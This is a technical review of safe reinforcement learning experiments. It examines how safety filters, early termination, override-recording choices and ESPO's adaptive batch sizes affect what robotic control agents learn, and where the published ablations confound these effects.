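A paper that compared the filter-trained 2D agent, tested with its filter, to a plain baseline tested without one would report a rise in success from 27% to 92%. The filter-trained agent's lead would be 19 points if both agents were tested with the filter, and 7 points if neither was. Most of the 65-point gain comes from using the filter during the test rather than from what the agent learned.

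Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent on the filter if its return and success drop sharply without it. By that standard, the 2D agents became dependent, while the 3D agents that paid a penalty for interventions did not. They conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence and that a penalty reduces it.

The drop from 0.92 to 0.34 overstates how much the agent had learned to rely on the filter, because the baseline agents, which trained without a filter, also fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The results for the explicit ASIF filter are better evidence of dependence, because removing it lowered the 2D baseline by 24 points and the agents trained with the filter and no penalty by 73 points.

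The wide spread in success can't show that dependence is a matter of chance, though they take it to suggest that some seeds produced dependent agents and others didn't. Each test either succeeds or fails, so a success rate of 0.34 has a standard deviation of √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.47, which is the figure they report, however the successes are divided among the agents. Results for each seed would show whether the agents differed in this way.

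Whether to test an agent with the filter on depends on what people will deploy. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) judges agents by their final performance with the filter on, which makes sense if the filter will stay on the robot. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as a permanent part of the environment, so the policy needs to learn only the task. In that case, it is fine for the agent to depend on the filter, provided the filter never fails. But experimenters need to test with the filter off to find out what the agent learned from training with it.

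### Is the penalty more important than safe exploration?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that reward shaping (here, adding the penalty) is generally more important than safe exploration (filtering actions during training). Agents trained with a penalty had higher and more consistent learning curves, and the filter sped up PPO's learning much more when combined with a penalty.

The returns strongly support the reported gains, but the comparison favors agents trained with the speeding penalty. In 3D with the explicit simplex filter, the penalty alone raised the return by 25.7 and the filter alone by 1.9. The test return includes this penalty, which the baseline and filter-only agents never received in training, so they were bound to do badly on it.

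Success is a fairer measure because docking meant the same thing for every agent. In 3D the penalty still helped more, adding 0.66 to the success rate against 0.32 for the filter. In 2D the filter helped more, adding 0.36 against 0.21 for the penalty, but the differences between repeats are large enough to account for this reversal. Agents clearly learned to respect the speed limit from the penalty, but it is much less certain that the penalty did more than the filter to teach them to dock.

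The SAC results add little because SAC agents almost never docked in any configuration. Those with a penalty mostly ran out the 1,000 steps without speeding or docking. Hamilton and colleagues take this as evidence that safe exploration can't replace a well-designed reward. But SAC also failed under the reward with the penalty, and they acknowledge that its designers had chosen the values with PPO in mind. The docking results are therefore also poor evidence that filters help on-policy algorithms more than off-policy ones. Hamilton and colleagues base that conclusion mainly on the pendulum results.

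### How far do these results reach?

Hamilton and colleagues used only three tasks, and two of them are versions of the same docking problem. They chose the three because they knew of no other environments that came with a filter.

The published discount factor for PPO on the pendulum is 0.0, and Hamilton's dissertation gives the same value. A learner with that setting ignores every reward after the next one. This may be enough to balance a pendulum with a strong motor, but the result is a poor guide to tasks that need planning. For docking, PPO used a learning rate of 0.001344 and a discount factor of 0.988633, which look like the output of an automated search. Hamilton and colleagues call their settings established but don't explain which configuration they were established for. If that configuration had no filter, using the same settings for every agent may have favoured the unfiltered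 ones.

The scores also don't fully match the description of the filter. In 2D, agents from the "filter only" configuration averaged a return of −22.5 with the explicit simplex filter on. At the published penalty rate, their 242 interventions per episode would account for only about −0.24 of that, and a failed docking for another −1. Either the agents were still speeding despite the filter, or the experiment used different penalties from the published ones.

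Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly, and newer experiments often omit the configuration that did so well in it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid world containing lava, either without a shield or with one of two strengths. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. The experiment did not include an unshielded agent with an added penalty, which would have shown how much of that difference required a shield.

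*Learning When to Act* (2026) has a similar gap. Its method learns both how to control a machine and how long to wait before the next control signal. Longer waits count as better. Without the filter, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole. The paper attributes this drop to removing the filter, but the experiment removed both the filter's overrides and the penalty for triggering them. In the docking study, the penalty alone accounted for most of the improvement in return, so it could account for much of the drop here too. Two more training runs, one with only the overrides and one with only the penalty, would separate the two effects.

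## How does stopping or overriding the agent change what it learns from?

If a simulator ends every episode at the first violation, the agent collects fewer unsafe steps and starts new episodes more often. If a filter replaces unsafe actions instead, the episode continues, but the agent learns from actions it didn't choose. Either way, the training data change even if the designer alters nothing else.

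### Ending the episode at a violation

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turned early stopping into a method of its own. They start from a CMDP with a fixed episode length and a cost limit C, and they keep a running total b of the cost so far. Once b exceeds C, the agent moves to an extra state that it can't leave and receives a termination reward r_e. The reward becomes

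r′(s, b, a) = r(s, a) if b ≤ C, and r_e if b > C.

This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a constraint, so any standard algorithm can train on it. Sun and colleagues prove that the best policy for this problem is also the best policy for the original CMDP, as long as r_e is low enough that breaking the limit never yields a higher return than staying within it.

The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic. A fixed policy then has the same cost in every episode from a given start, so limiting the average cost is the same as limiting the cost of each episode. In Safety Gym, where the layout changes at random, stopping every episode that goes over the limit is stricter than limiting the average.

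In their experiments, they made the rule even stricter by ending the episode at the first cost, even on Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25 or 50. On a task with a simulated car, this earned more reward at a lower cost than a version that tracked the remaining budget. They note that it would fail if a robot started inside a ring of hazards and could reach its goal only by crossing the ring once. A budget of 1 permits the crossing, but if the episode ends at the first cost, the robot never learns what to do outside the ring.

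Their theoretical argument for the method's efficiency is about data. It compares the worst-case regret, which is the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, with and without early termination. If a task has |S| states and |S_c| of them are unsafe and inescapable, the regret without early termination is at least

|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

times as large. With 100 states, 40 of them unsafe, that is 100/61, or about 1.6. The agent saves this effort because it never explores beyond the edge of the unsafe region. The best policy is the same with or without early termination, so this benefit comes entirely from a change in sampling.

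### More starts from the same number of steps

Suppose a robot trains for one million steps. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, it starts 1,000 episodes. If violations end every episode at step 250, it starts 4,000. It then spends 400,000 steps in the first 100 steps of an episode instead of 100,000, and none beyond step 250 instead of 750,000, even though the reward, the cost and the limit stay the same. In Safety Gym, each episode also starts with a new layout, and practising on four times as many layouts could improve the final score by itself.

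The effect fades as the robot learns. Early in training, the robot soon hits a hazard, which ends the episode, so episodes are short and numerous. Later, episodes lengthen towards 1,000 steps, and the robot sees more of the states that come late in an episode. Early termination therefore works like a curriculum that begins near the starting state and moves outwards, which might help even an agent whose objective doesn't include safety.

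Stopping or overriding the agent can also leave it with too little variety in what it learns from. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation, and show it with an agent that moves at random from the centre of a map with lava on it. When the agent could ignore the lava, it spread across the map, but when lava ended the episode, it stayed within a much smaller area. They therefore added a recurrent network, which reads the last few steps and is meant to help the policy cope with unfamiliar states.

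The full method succeeded in 10 out of 10 cases on an easy maze and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 3 and 1, CPO in 4 and 0, and TD3, the off-policy algorithm that the full method builds on, in 2 and 2. The full method differs from PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in its early termination, its recurrent network and its off-policy learning, and the success rates don't show how much each contributed.

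The walking experiments are more informative because they cover all four combinations of early termination and the recurrent network. Three simulated bodies had to move forward without falling. TD3 learned to walk only with early termination, whether or not it had the recurrent network, and it learned faster with the network.

Early termination clearly improved performance here, and it must have done so by changing how the agent learned. It didn't change which policy was best, because an agent that falls over doesn't get far, so the best walker would stay upright even without a rule against falling. Sun and colleagues call such a rule a loose constraint. The agent may have benefited either from spending less time on the ground or from losing future reward whenever it fell.

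### When stopping is a punishment, and when it is a relief

If a robot earns 1 point per step and its episode ends at step 250 instead of step 1,000, it loses 750 points. Stopping then acts as a large penalty even if r_e is zero. The penalty is smaller for later violations, so a robot stopped at step 900 loses only 100 points.

If rewards are negative, an agent can score higher by ending the episode early. In the maze, the agent loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches the goal, and an episode lasts 32 steps, so an agent that never finds the goal scores −3.2. If it walks into lava after 5 steps, it scores −0.5 plus r_e. With r_e at −1, the total is −1.5, so entering the lava is better than wandering until time runs out. Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10 in the maze, which lowers the total to −10.5 and makes wandering better. They used −1 in their other environments. Lower values of r_e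 made the agents more cautious, which reduced both cost and return.

Walking tasks usually give a bonus for each step the body stays up, worth 1,000 points over a full episode for two of the bodies and 5,000 for the humanoid. Sun and colleagues removed this bonus during training because every agent would have collected all of it without early termination, and the returns would not have been comparable. This also meant that an agent stopped after a fall no longer lost the rest of the bonus. It still lost any reward it would have received for moving forward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

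Two more training runs could separate the effect of the extra starts from that of the punishment. In the first, the simulator would reset after a fall, giving the agent the extra starts, but the learner would remove the punishment by adding an estimate of the reward that would have followed. This estimate would be rough, because the agent would have no experience of getting up again. In the second, the simulator would let the body keep struggling on the ground, so the agent would get no extra starts, but the learner would keep the punishment by ignoring any reward after the fall when judging earlier actions. Stopping an agent at random, so that its episodes are as short as those of an agent reset after falls, would also give it the extra starts.

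A comparison needs to end episodes under the same conditions for every agent, as Hamilton and colleagues insisted. If only the safe method's episodes end at violations, that method gets a different reward and a different set of starting states as well as a constraint.

### What to record when a filter replaces an action

An override leaves the learner with two actions for one step: the one the policy proposed and the one the machine executed. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare four ways of recording such a step. Suppose a car's policy proposes an acceleration of 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.3, and the car earns a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.5 for needing the filter, the records would be:

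| Choice | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.8 | 1 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Executed action | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both | 0.8 and 0.3, in separate records | 0.5 and 1 |

The next state is always the one the car actually reached.

If the proposed action is recorded, the learner learns that 0.8 leads to a safe state and a reward of 1, which is true as long as the filter stays on the car. The learner has no incentive to stop proposing 0.8, so if somebody later removes the filter, the car will accelerate at 0.8. Adding a penalty creates an incentive to propose a safer action.

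Recording the executed action describes the car's physics accurately but omits the proposal. An off-policy algorithm can use such a record, but it gets no evidence about 0.8 and may overestimate that action's value. PPO has a more serious problem. It makes a recorded action more likely if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse, but this update assumes that PPO's own policy chose the action, when here the filter chose it.

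Recording both the agent's proposed action and the filter's replacement also changes the sampling. If the filter intervenes on 400 of 1,000 steps, the learner gets 1,400 records, 800 of them from overridden steps. Moments near the safety boundary then make up 57% of the training data instead of 40%. The effect is similar to deliberately replaying dangerous moments more often.

Another option is to treat the override as the end of the episode. SAILR, a method that Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), hands control to a backup policy when the proposed action's expected future cost exceeds that of the backup policy's action by more than a threshold. The learner treats the takeover as a termination with a penalty, while the backup policy keeps the machine under control. Because its episode ends at the takeover, the learner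 gets no practice at recovering from near-violations.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues also compared three kinds of filter. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be chosen at random or come from a backup controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Masking prevents the policy from choosing an unsafe action. With continuous actions, their version of masking maps the policy's whole range of actions into the safe range.

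The main test was to stabilise a simulated quadrotor flying in a vertical plane under random disturbances. Five algorithms were trained, with ten seeds for each configuration. All the filters used the same precomputed set of safe states, and no filtered agent ever left it. Because the filters were equally safe, any difference in reward between them must come from which safe actions they chose and what the agents learned.

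Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection. When the learner recorded the proposed action, SAC needed correction on 5% of steps with random replacement and 52% with projection. The rates for TD3 were 12% and 26%.

This is probably partly because the two filters give the agent different experience. Projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries those borderline actions far more often than the ones inside. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left the quadrotor with very few safe actions on the next step. Random replacement spreads the agent's actions across the whole safe range, which adds exploration. It may also discourage unsafe proposals without any penalty, because a random safe action is usually worse than a well-chosen one, whereas projection gives the agent an action close to the one it proposed.

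Masking scored better than replacement and projection with TD3, but worse than both with continuous PPO. Scores closer to zero are better. With TD3, masking scored −0.16, replacement −0.19 and projection −0.25. With continuous PPO, masking scored −0.43, replacement −0.39 and projection −0.31.

Filters weren't always necessary for a good final policy, either. Without a filter, PPO scored −0.86 with continuous actions and broke the safety limits 94% of the time. Choosing from a fixed list of actions instead, it scored −0.11 with no violations in the final tests, matching PPO's best result with a filter.

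### Why the executed action helped one filter and hurt another

Averaged over the five algorithms, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the best training results for both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes the action more. The executed action is then less likely to be one the policy would have chosen, which matters for algorithms that assume their data came from their own policy.

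The final quadrotor tests suggest that the algorithm matters more than the filter. These are the average rewards, with random replacement:

| Algorithm | Filter | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| PPO, continuous | projection | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| PPO, discrete | replacement | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.42 | −0.38 |
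| PPO, discrete | projection | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.35 |
| TD3 | replacement | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| TD3 | projection | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| SAC | replacement | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| SAC | projection | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.20 |

Under PPO, recording the executed action instead of the proposed one lowered the reward with both filters. The reward fell most with replacement, from −0.13 to −0.42, as the explanation predicts. But with continuous actions it fell more with projection than with replacement, which the explanation doesn't predict. Under the off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC, recording the executed action made little difference with replacement and helped slightly with projection. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and recording the executed action only with off-policy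 algorithms. The docking study by Hamilton and colleagues fits this pattern, since recording the corrected action under PPO stopped nearly all learning.

The 0.29-point loss with discrete PPO came from changing which action was recorded, as the filter, the safe set and the task were all the same. If two teams tested the same filter but recorded different actions, one could conclude that it barely affects learning and the other that it severely harms it.

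### Is the filter part of the environment or part of the policy?

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied two ways to use a projection filter. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent can propose any action and learns from what happens. The designer can also make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that the agent's action is already safe when it reaches the environment. In that case, the learning algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the filtered action.

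The best achievable return is provably the same whether the designer treats the safety filter as part of the agent or part of the environment, because any action the agent proposes leads to the same executed action, next state and reward. For some algorithms, the training is also identical. A2C, a simple on-policy algorithm, learns a value for each state but not for individual actions, so it makes exactly the same updates either way if it starts from the same network weights. In the experiments, both versions of A2C scored −66.09 on a quadrotor task.

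The formula behind this result also helps explain PPO's trouble with executed actions. For a policy that chooses at random, the correct update combines the outcome of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one. Using the executed action's probability instead biases the update. The analysis doesn't cover PPO, which modifies the basic formula, but PPO also uses the probability of the recorded action.

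TD3 learns a value for each action and improves its policy by following the slope of that value. Projection can remove the slope. If the highest safe acceleration is 0.3, then proposals of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 all become 0.3 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that 0.5 was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

When the filter is part of the environment, the true value is constant for proposals above 0.3, but TD3's imperfect estimate of it may still slope in a useful direction. When the filter is part of the policy, the executed action is min(u, 0.3) for a proposal u. Its derivative with respect to u is exactly zero whenever u is above 0.3, so a better value estimate can't help. With several action dimensions, the agent can still learn to move along the safety boundary but not back towards it.

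Designers can restore the missing information. When the filter is part of the environment, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. When the filter is part of the policy, they can add that distance to the training loss or, as Markgraf and colleagues propose, train a second network to predict future penalties. The table gives average TD3 returns on Markgraf and colleagues' four tasks, using the best result for each kind of correction.

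| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without corrections, treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on three of the four tasks. With corrections, treating it as part of the policy was better on three, though this took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

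This comparison favors the corrected versions. Each figure in the penalty column is the best of four penalty weights, and each figure in the last column is the best of eight set-ups, while the uncorrected versions had only one set-up each. With seven training runs per set-up and a wide spread between episodes, some of the improvement is probably due to chance in which set-up scored best. This selection doesn't affect the gaps between the two uncorrected versions. On the quadrotor, the 17-point gap is between two ways of training with the same filter, so neither the constraint nor a deliberate change in sampling can explain it.

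The penalty also needs careful tuning. On the pendulum, A2C with the filter in the environment scored −177 without a penalty, and the filter intervened 170 times per episode. A penalty weight of 0.5 raised the score to −25 and almost eliminated interventions. A weight of 2 gave a score of −156, so somebody who tried only that weight would conclude that the penalty hardly helps.

### Does a filter limit how well the agent can do?

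*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a filter need not reduce performance if it is permissive enough, although researchers often assume that it does because it takes options away from the agent. The theorem concerns failures that must never happen, so its setting has no cost budget, unlike a CMDP.

The proof uses the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in this set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe.

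With such a filter, the agent stays safe throughout training, whatever it proposes. Any algorithm that would converge on an ordinary problem of this type also converges on the filtered one. A policy that is nearly optimal in the filtered environment is equally close to the best safe policy for the original problem, as long as it runs with the same filter. The last result holds because the filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every other policy safe, so the agent loses no safe policies and gains nothing by proposing unsafe actions.

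The theorem assumes that:

- a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time
- every training episode starts in the safe set
- the environment's dynamics and rewards don't change over time, and rewards are bounded

The first assumption is the most demanding. Finding the largest safe set is hard for machines with many moving parts, so practical filters usually use a smaller one and block some safe actions. If the only route to a goal is a gap between two hazards, and the filter keeps the robot further from hazards than the gap allows, the robot can never reach the goal, and the theorem doesn't apply to that filter.

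The result also compares the filtered agent only with other safe policies, so a policy that takes an occasional risk might achieve a higher return. It doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns, and algorithms that use neural networks often have no guarantee of converging. Markgraf and colleagues found large differences between two versions of TD3 whose best achievable returns were provably equal, so a result about the best policy may be of little use in predicting the policy that training finds.

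In experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, the filtered agents had no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. Given the theorem, we would expect a match if the best policy is safe anyway. The filter can't raise the best achievable return, so where the filtered agents did better, it must have either helped them learn, perhaps by keeping them in more useful states, or corrected their mistakes during the tests.

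### An ablation that removes two things at once

*Learning When to Act*, a 2026 study in which the agent also chooses how long to wait between control signals, illustrates how hard it is to judge how much credit a safety filter deserves. Before each action, the filter predicts whether the machine will tilt too far by the next decision. If so, a backup controller takes over and sets the next wait to the minimum, and the agent loses 100 points.

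In the pendulum experiment that tested the filter's contribution, the agent could earn at most 2 points per step for stability and 8 for long waits, so the penalty for one override cancelled the reward from at least ten perfect steps. Removing the filter removed both the overrides and this penalty, so either change could explain the shorter waits that followed.

The more useful of the two missing runs would keep the penalty and drop the override. The filter would still deduct 100 points whenever it would have intervened, but the machine would execute the agent's own action instead of the backup controller's. The agent would therefore visit, and learn from, states that the override would have prevented. Comparing this run with the full method would show what the overrides add when the penalty is present, and comparing it with the run that has neither would show what the penalty does alone.

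The opposite run, with overrides but no 100-point deduction, would be slightly harder to interpret because an override still lowers the agent's reward. The reward for long waits depends on a moving average, and a forced minimum wait lowers that average. For an agent that had been waiting as long as possible on the pendulum, one override would cut this part of the reward from 8 to about 5.1 on that step. The loss is small compared with 100 points, but the agent could still learn to avoid overrides because of it.

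## When a method changes both its constraint rule and its sampling, which gets the credit?

Some methods make a sampling change part of the safety mechanism itself. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, introduced ESPO, which uses the reward and cost gradients to determine both how to update the policy and how much data to collect next. They report higher returns than earlier methods, costs within the limit and fewer samples. They also published enough of their settings to reconstruct where the saving in samples came from.

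### How ESPO updates the policy

After each batch, ESPO compares the policy's measured cost with the limit b. The designer sets a margin h⁺ above the limit and a margin h⁻, which is zero or negative, below it. These margins define three modes, and the middle one has two versions:

| Measured cost | Update | Next batch |
|---|---|---|
| above b + h⁺ | reduce cost only | smaller |
| in between, gradients conflict | both, after projection | default or larger |
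| in between, no conflict | both, as a weighted average | smaller |
| below b + h⁻ | raise reward only | smaller |

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters improves something fastest. Let g_r be the gradient for raising reward and g_c the gradient for reducing cost. If the angle between them is more than 90°, a small step along either one makes the other objective worse, and ESPO counts this as a conflict. It then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

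g_r′ = g_r − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c  and  g_c′ = g_c − (g_r·g_c / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with reward gradient g_r = (1, 0) and cost gradient g_c = (−3, 4), about 127° apart. Their average is (−1, 2), and a step in that direction lowers the reward. Projection turns the gradients into (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 4). A step along their new average, (0.32, 2.24), improves both reward and cost.

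The batch rule adjusts a default size of X steps. The next batch has X(1 + ζ⁺) steps after a conflict and X(1 + ζ⁻) otherwise, where ζ⁺ ≥ 0 and ζ⁻ ≤ 0. Gu and colleagues reason that a balanced update needs more data when the objectives conflict, and that a fixed batch wastes samples when they don't.

The natural comparisons for ESPO are two older methods, CRPO and PCRPO. CRPO reduces cost when the policy is over the limit and raises reward when it isn't, always with the same batch size. PCRPO has the same three modes and projection as ESPO but keeps the batch size fixed. ESPO therefore differs from CRPO in both its constraint rule and its sampling, and from PCRPO mainly in its sampling.

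### Where the saved samples came from

Every method trained for 500 epochs, each with one batch and one round of updates. On three tasks from the Safety-MuJoCo benchmark, the default batch was 16,000 steps, so CRPO and PCRPO used 8 million samples. On two tasks in the OmniSafe library, the default batch was 20,000 steps, so the baselines used 10 million.

HumanoidStandup is a Safety-MuJoCo task in which a simulated humanoid tries to get up. ESPO's settings there were ζ⁺ = 0 and ζ⁻ = −0.5, so it collected 16,000 steps after a conflict and 8,000 otherwise. It could never use more than the baselines' 8 million samples, and would use fewer unless every update was a conflict. Part of the saving therefore follows from the settings alone.

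The reported totals also show roughly how often conflicts occurred. With n conflicts on HumanoidStandup, the total is 4,000,000 + 8,000n. Gu and colleagues report 5.1 million, so n is about 138. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to all five tasks.

| Task | Batch after a conflict | Batch otherwise | Baselines' total | ESPO's total | Saving | Implied conflicts in 500 updates |
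|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 17,600 | 11,200 | 8M | 5.7M | 29% | 16 |
| Walker2d | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8M | 6.2M | 22% | 275 |
| HumanoidStandup | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8M | 5.1M | 36% | 138 |
| Hopper | 22,000 | 12,000 | 10M | 7.3M | 27% | 130 |
| Ant | 22,000 | 12,000 | 10M | 7.6M | 24% | 160 |

This assumes that ζ⁺ and ζ⁻ stayed constant. ESPO can optionally shrink them during training, but if ζ⁻ had shrunk, the HumanoidStandup run would have needed at least 5.5 million samples, more than it used. The sample totals also rule out this option on Reacher and Hopper, but not on Walker2d or Ant.

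For HumanoidStandup, Gu and colleagues report that ESPO made 298 updates for reward only, 199 for both objectives and 3 for cost only. The 301 single-objective updates halved the batch regardless of the angle between the gradients. If the counts describe a typical run, these updates account for 2.4 million of the 2.9 million samples saved, and the angle test accounts for the remaining half million.

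On Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target, conflicts were so rare that ESPO trained with a nearly constant batch size of 11,200. PCRPO with a fixed batch of that size would have collected almost the same amount of data at every update, so adapting the batch to conflicts can explain very little of any gain ESPO made on this task.

Gu and colleagues report a saving of 25–29% in their abstract. These figures are probably the averages for the two sets of tasks, which are 25.5% on OmniSafe and 29% on Safety-MuJoCo. Savings on individual tasks run from about 22% to 36%, so anyone estimating the saving on a new task should expect a wider range than the abstract gives.

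### Which combinations did they run?

The three related methods fill three of the four cells:

| Constraint rule | Fixed batch | Adaptive batch |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or cost, one at a time | CRPO | no run |
| Three modes with projection | PCRPO | ESPO |

The comparison with PCRPO is the best evidence of what ESPO's sampling contributes. On HumanoidStandup, ESPO achieved a higher return than CRPO and about the same return as PCRPO, with 36% fewer samples than either and 26% less training time than PCRPO. Since PCRPO did about as well with a fixed batch size, I'd credit the higher return on this task to the constraint rule, and the reduction in samples and training time to the smaller batches.

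On Reacher and Walker2d, ESPO earned more reward than both baselines, which Gu and colleagues say struggled to stay within the limit. These gains are harder to explain by sampling, because on Walker2d ESPO used the same number of updates as PCRPO but less data, with batches that were never larger and often half the size. Noisier updates from the smaller batches may have helped ESPO explore, or the difference may be luck, since the experiments may have used as few as three seeds.

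The margins are another possible explanation. On two of the three tasks, they ruled out one of ESPO's three modes. On Walker2d, h⁺ was infinite, so ESPO never switched to reducing cost alone. On Reacher, h⁺ was 0 and h⁻ was minus infinity, so it never switched to raising reward alone. Gu and colleagues list one pair of margins for each task and don't say whether PCRPO used the same ones. If it didn't, ESPO and PCRPO had different constraint rules as well as different batches.

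The untested combination, CRPO with adaptive batches, would show whether the batch rule helps a simpler method. But CRPO pursues one objective at a time, and ESPO's rule shrinks the batch whenever only one objective is being pursued. Applied unchanged, the rule would give CRPO a constant batch of 8,000 samples on HumanoidStandup, for a total of 4 million. To test the conflict signal, an experimenter would have to make CRPO compute both gradients at every update, only to choose the next batch size.

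Filling that cell still wouldn't show whether the timing of the large batches matters. Three more runs on HumanoidStandup would help:

- **PCRPO stopped at 5.1 million samples.** This allows it about 319 updates. If its return had already levelled off by then, the baselines' 8 million was simply more than the task required. Readers can estimate this by eye from the learning curves, which plot return against samples, but Gu and colleagues don't report the figure.
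- **PCRPO with a fixed batch of 10,200.** It would make 500 updates from the same 5.1 million samples as ESPO. If it did equally well, a smaller batch would be enough and nobody would need the adaptive rule.
- **ESPO's own batch sizes in shuffled order.** The learner would get the same mixture of large and small batches, but no longer matched to conflicts. If it did worse than ESPO, the timing would deserve some of the credit.

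The OmniSafe comparisons do less to isolate the cause of ESPO's gains. PPO-Lagrangian and CUP, another multiplier method, used a learning rate of 0.0003, while ESPO used 0.001, and they also updated their policies differently from ESPO. Gu and colleagues say that OmniSafe's developers had carefully tuned these baselines, so the comparison may be fair, but several differences could still contribute to ESPO's lead. PCPO, which projects its updates back towards the limit, is a closer match because it shared every listed setting with ESPO except the number of steps in each batch. Like ESPO, it stayed within the limit on Hopper, but it got less reward.

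### What the ablations varied

In one ablation, Gu and colleagues trained ESPO on Walker2d with cost limits of 30 and 40. The returns were similar, but training took 63 minutes at the limit of 30 and 58 minutes at 40. They attribute the extra time to more conflicts at the stricter limit, which require more samples. Both runs used the full method, so the ablation shows that ESPO works at both limits but doesn't separate the effect of its constraint rule from that of its sampling.

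Another ablation changed only the batch sizes. One setting used the default batch size after a conflict and half that size otherwise, and the other raised the batch size after a conflict by 20%. The larger batches gave a higher return but took 67 minutes instead of 58, compared with 71 for CRPO. Because the constraint rule stayed the same, this is the clearest published evidence that sampling affects ESPO's return. However, the larger setting also collected more data in total, and an extra 3,200 steps after randomly chosen updates might have helped just as much.

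The third analysis counts update types. ESPO pursued reward, alone or together with cost, in 497 of its 500 updates on HumanoidStandup, while CRPO did so in 178. Part of this gap follows from how ESPO defines its modes. The cost limit b was 1,400 and h⁺ was 300, so ESPO kept pursuing reward until the cost passed 1,700. Gu and colleagues also prove that ESPO can keep the cost below b + h⁺ once it gets there, if the learning rate is small enough and the weights on the two gradients suit the situation. The proof doesn't involve the batch size, so by their own argument the constraint rule is what keeps the cost below that level.

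The conference version adds tests of learning rates and gradient weights, but none of the ablations turns off only the adaptive batch.

The safety results also depend on when safety optimisation began. On the Safety-MuJoCo tasks, Gu and colleagues delayed it for 40 epochs to encourage exploration. At the default batch size, that is 640,000 steps, or 8% of a baseline's training, during which the policy was not trained to limit cost. The delay appears among the benchmark's general settings, so the baselines probably had it too. If only ESPO had it, the delay would be another co-intervention.

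### The theoretical case for more data in a conflict

Gu and colleagues prove that ESPO needs fewer samples than the same algorithm without adaptive batches to come within a given distance of the best return and the cost limit. Their argument is about how much estimation errors matter. In the two-parameter example, the projected update (0.32, 2.24) equals 2 × g_r + 0.56 × g_c, while the plain average would have been 0.5 × g_r + 0.5 × g_c. An error in the estimated reward gradient therefore counts four times as much after projection than in the plain average, so it makes sense to estimate the gradients more precisely during a conflict.

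The proof assumes that the error falls linearly with batch size. If so, moving samples from updates where errors matter little to updates where they matter a lot reduces the total error, so the algorithm can reach the same accuracy with fewer samples. The published algebra mistakenly treats the cosine of the angle as positive during a conflict, although it is negative above 90°. Correcting the sign changes the formula for the weights, but errors still matter more during a conflict, so the main idea holds.

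The experiments don't follow the proposition closely. It describes moving samples from one kind of update to another, while the settings for Walker2d and HumanoidStandup only removed samples. The straight-line assumption is reasonable for small changes in batch size, but these settings halve the batch. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the batch increases it by about 41%. The proof also leaves out reward-only updates, which produced most of the saving on HumanoidStandup. The proposition shows that a good allocation exists, but we don't know whether ESPO's settings came close to it.

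### A second policy that looks for violations

ESPO changes how much data the learner gets, whereas FDPI, introduced in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026), changes what the data contains. FDPI deliberately collects more unsafe steps so that the agent can learn more accurately which situations are dangerous.

The constraint rule in FDPI relies on a feasibility function, which estimates how soon a policy will break a safety rule from a given state x:

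F(x) = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With their discount factor of 0.97, F is 0.74 if the violation is 10 steps away, 0.05 if it is 100 steps away, and 0 if it never comes. The agent treats an action as safe if the estimate for that state and action is at most 0.1, which corresponds to a violation about 76 steps away. When its action is safe by this test, the policy pursues reward. Otherwise it tries to lower the estimate.

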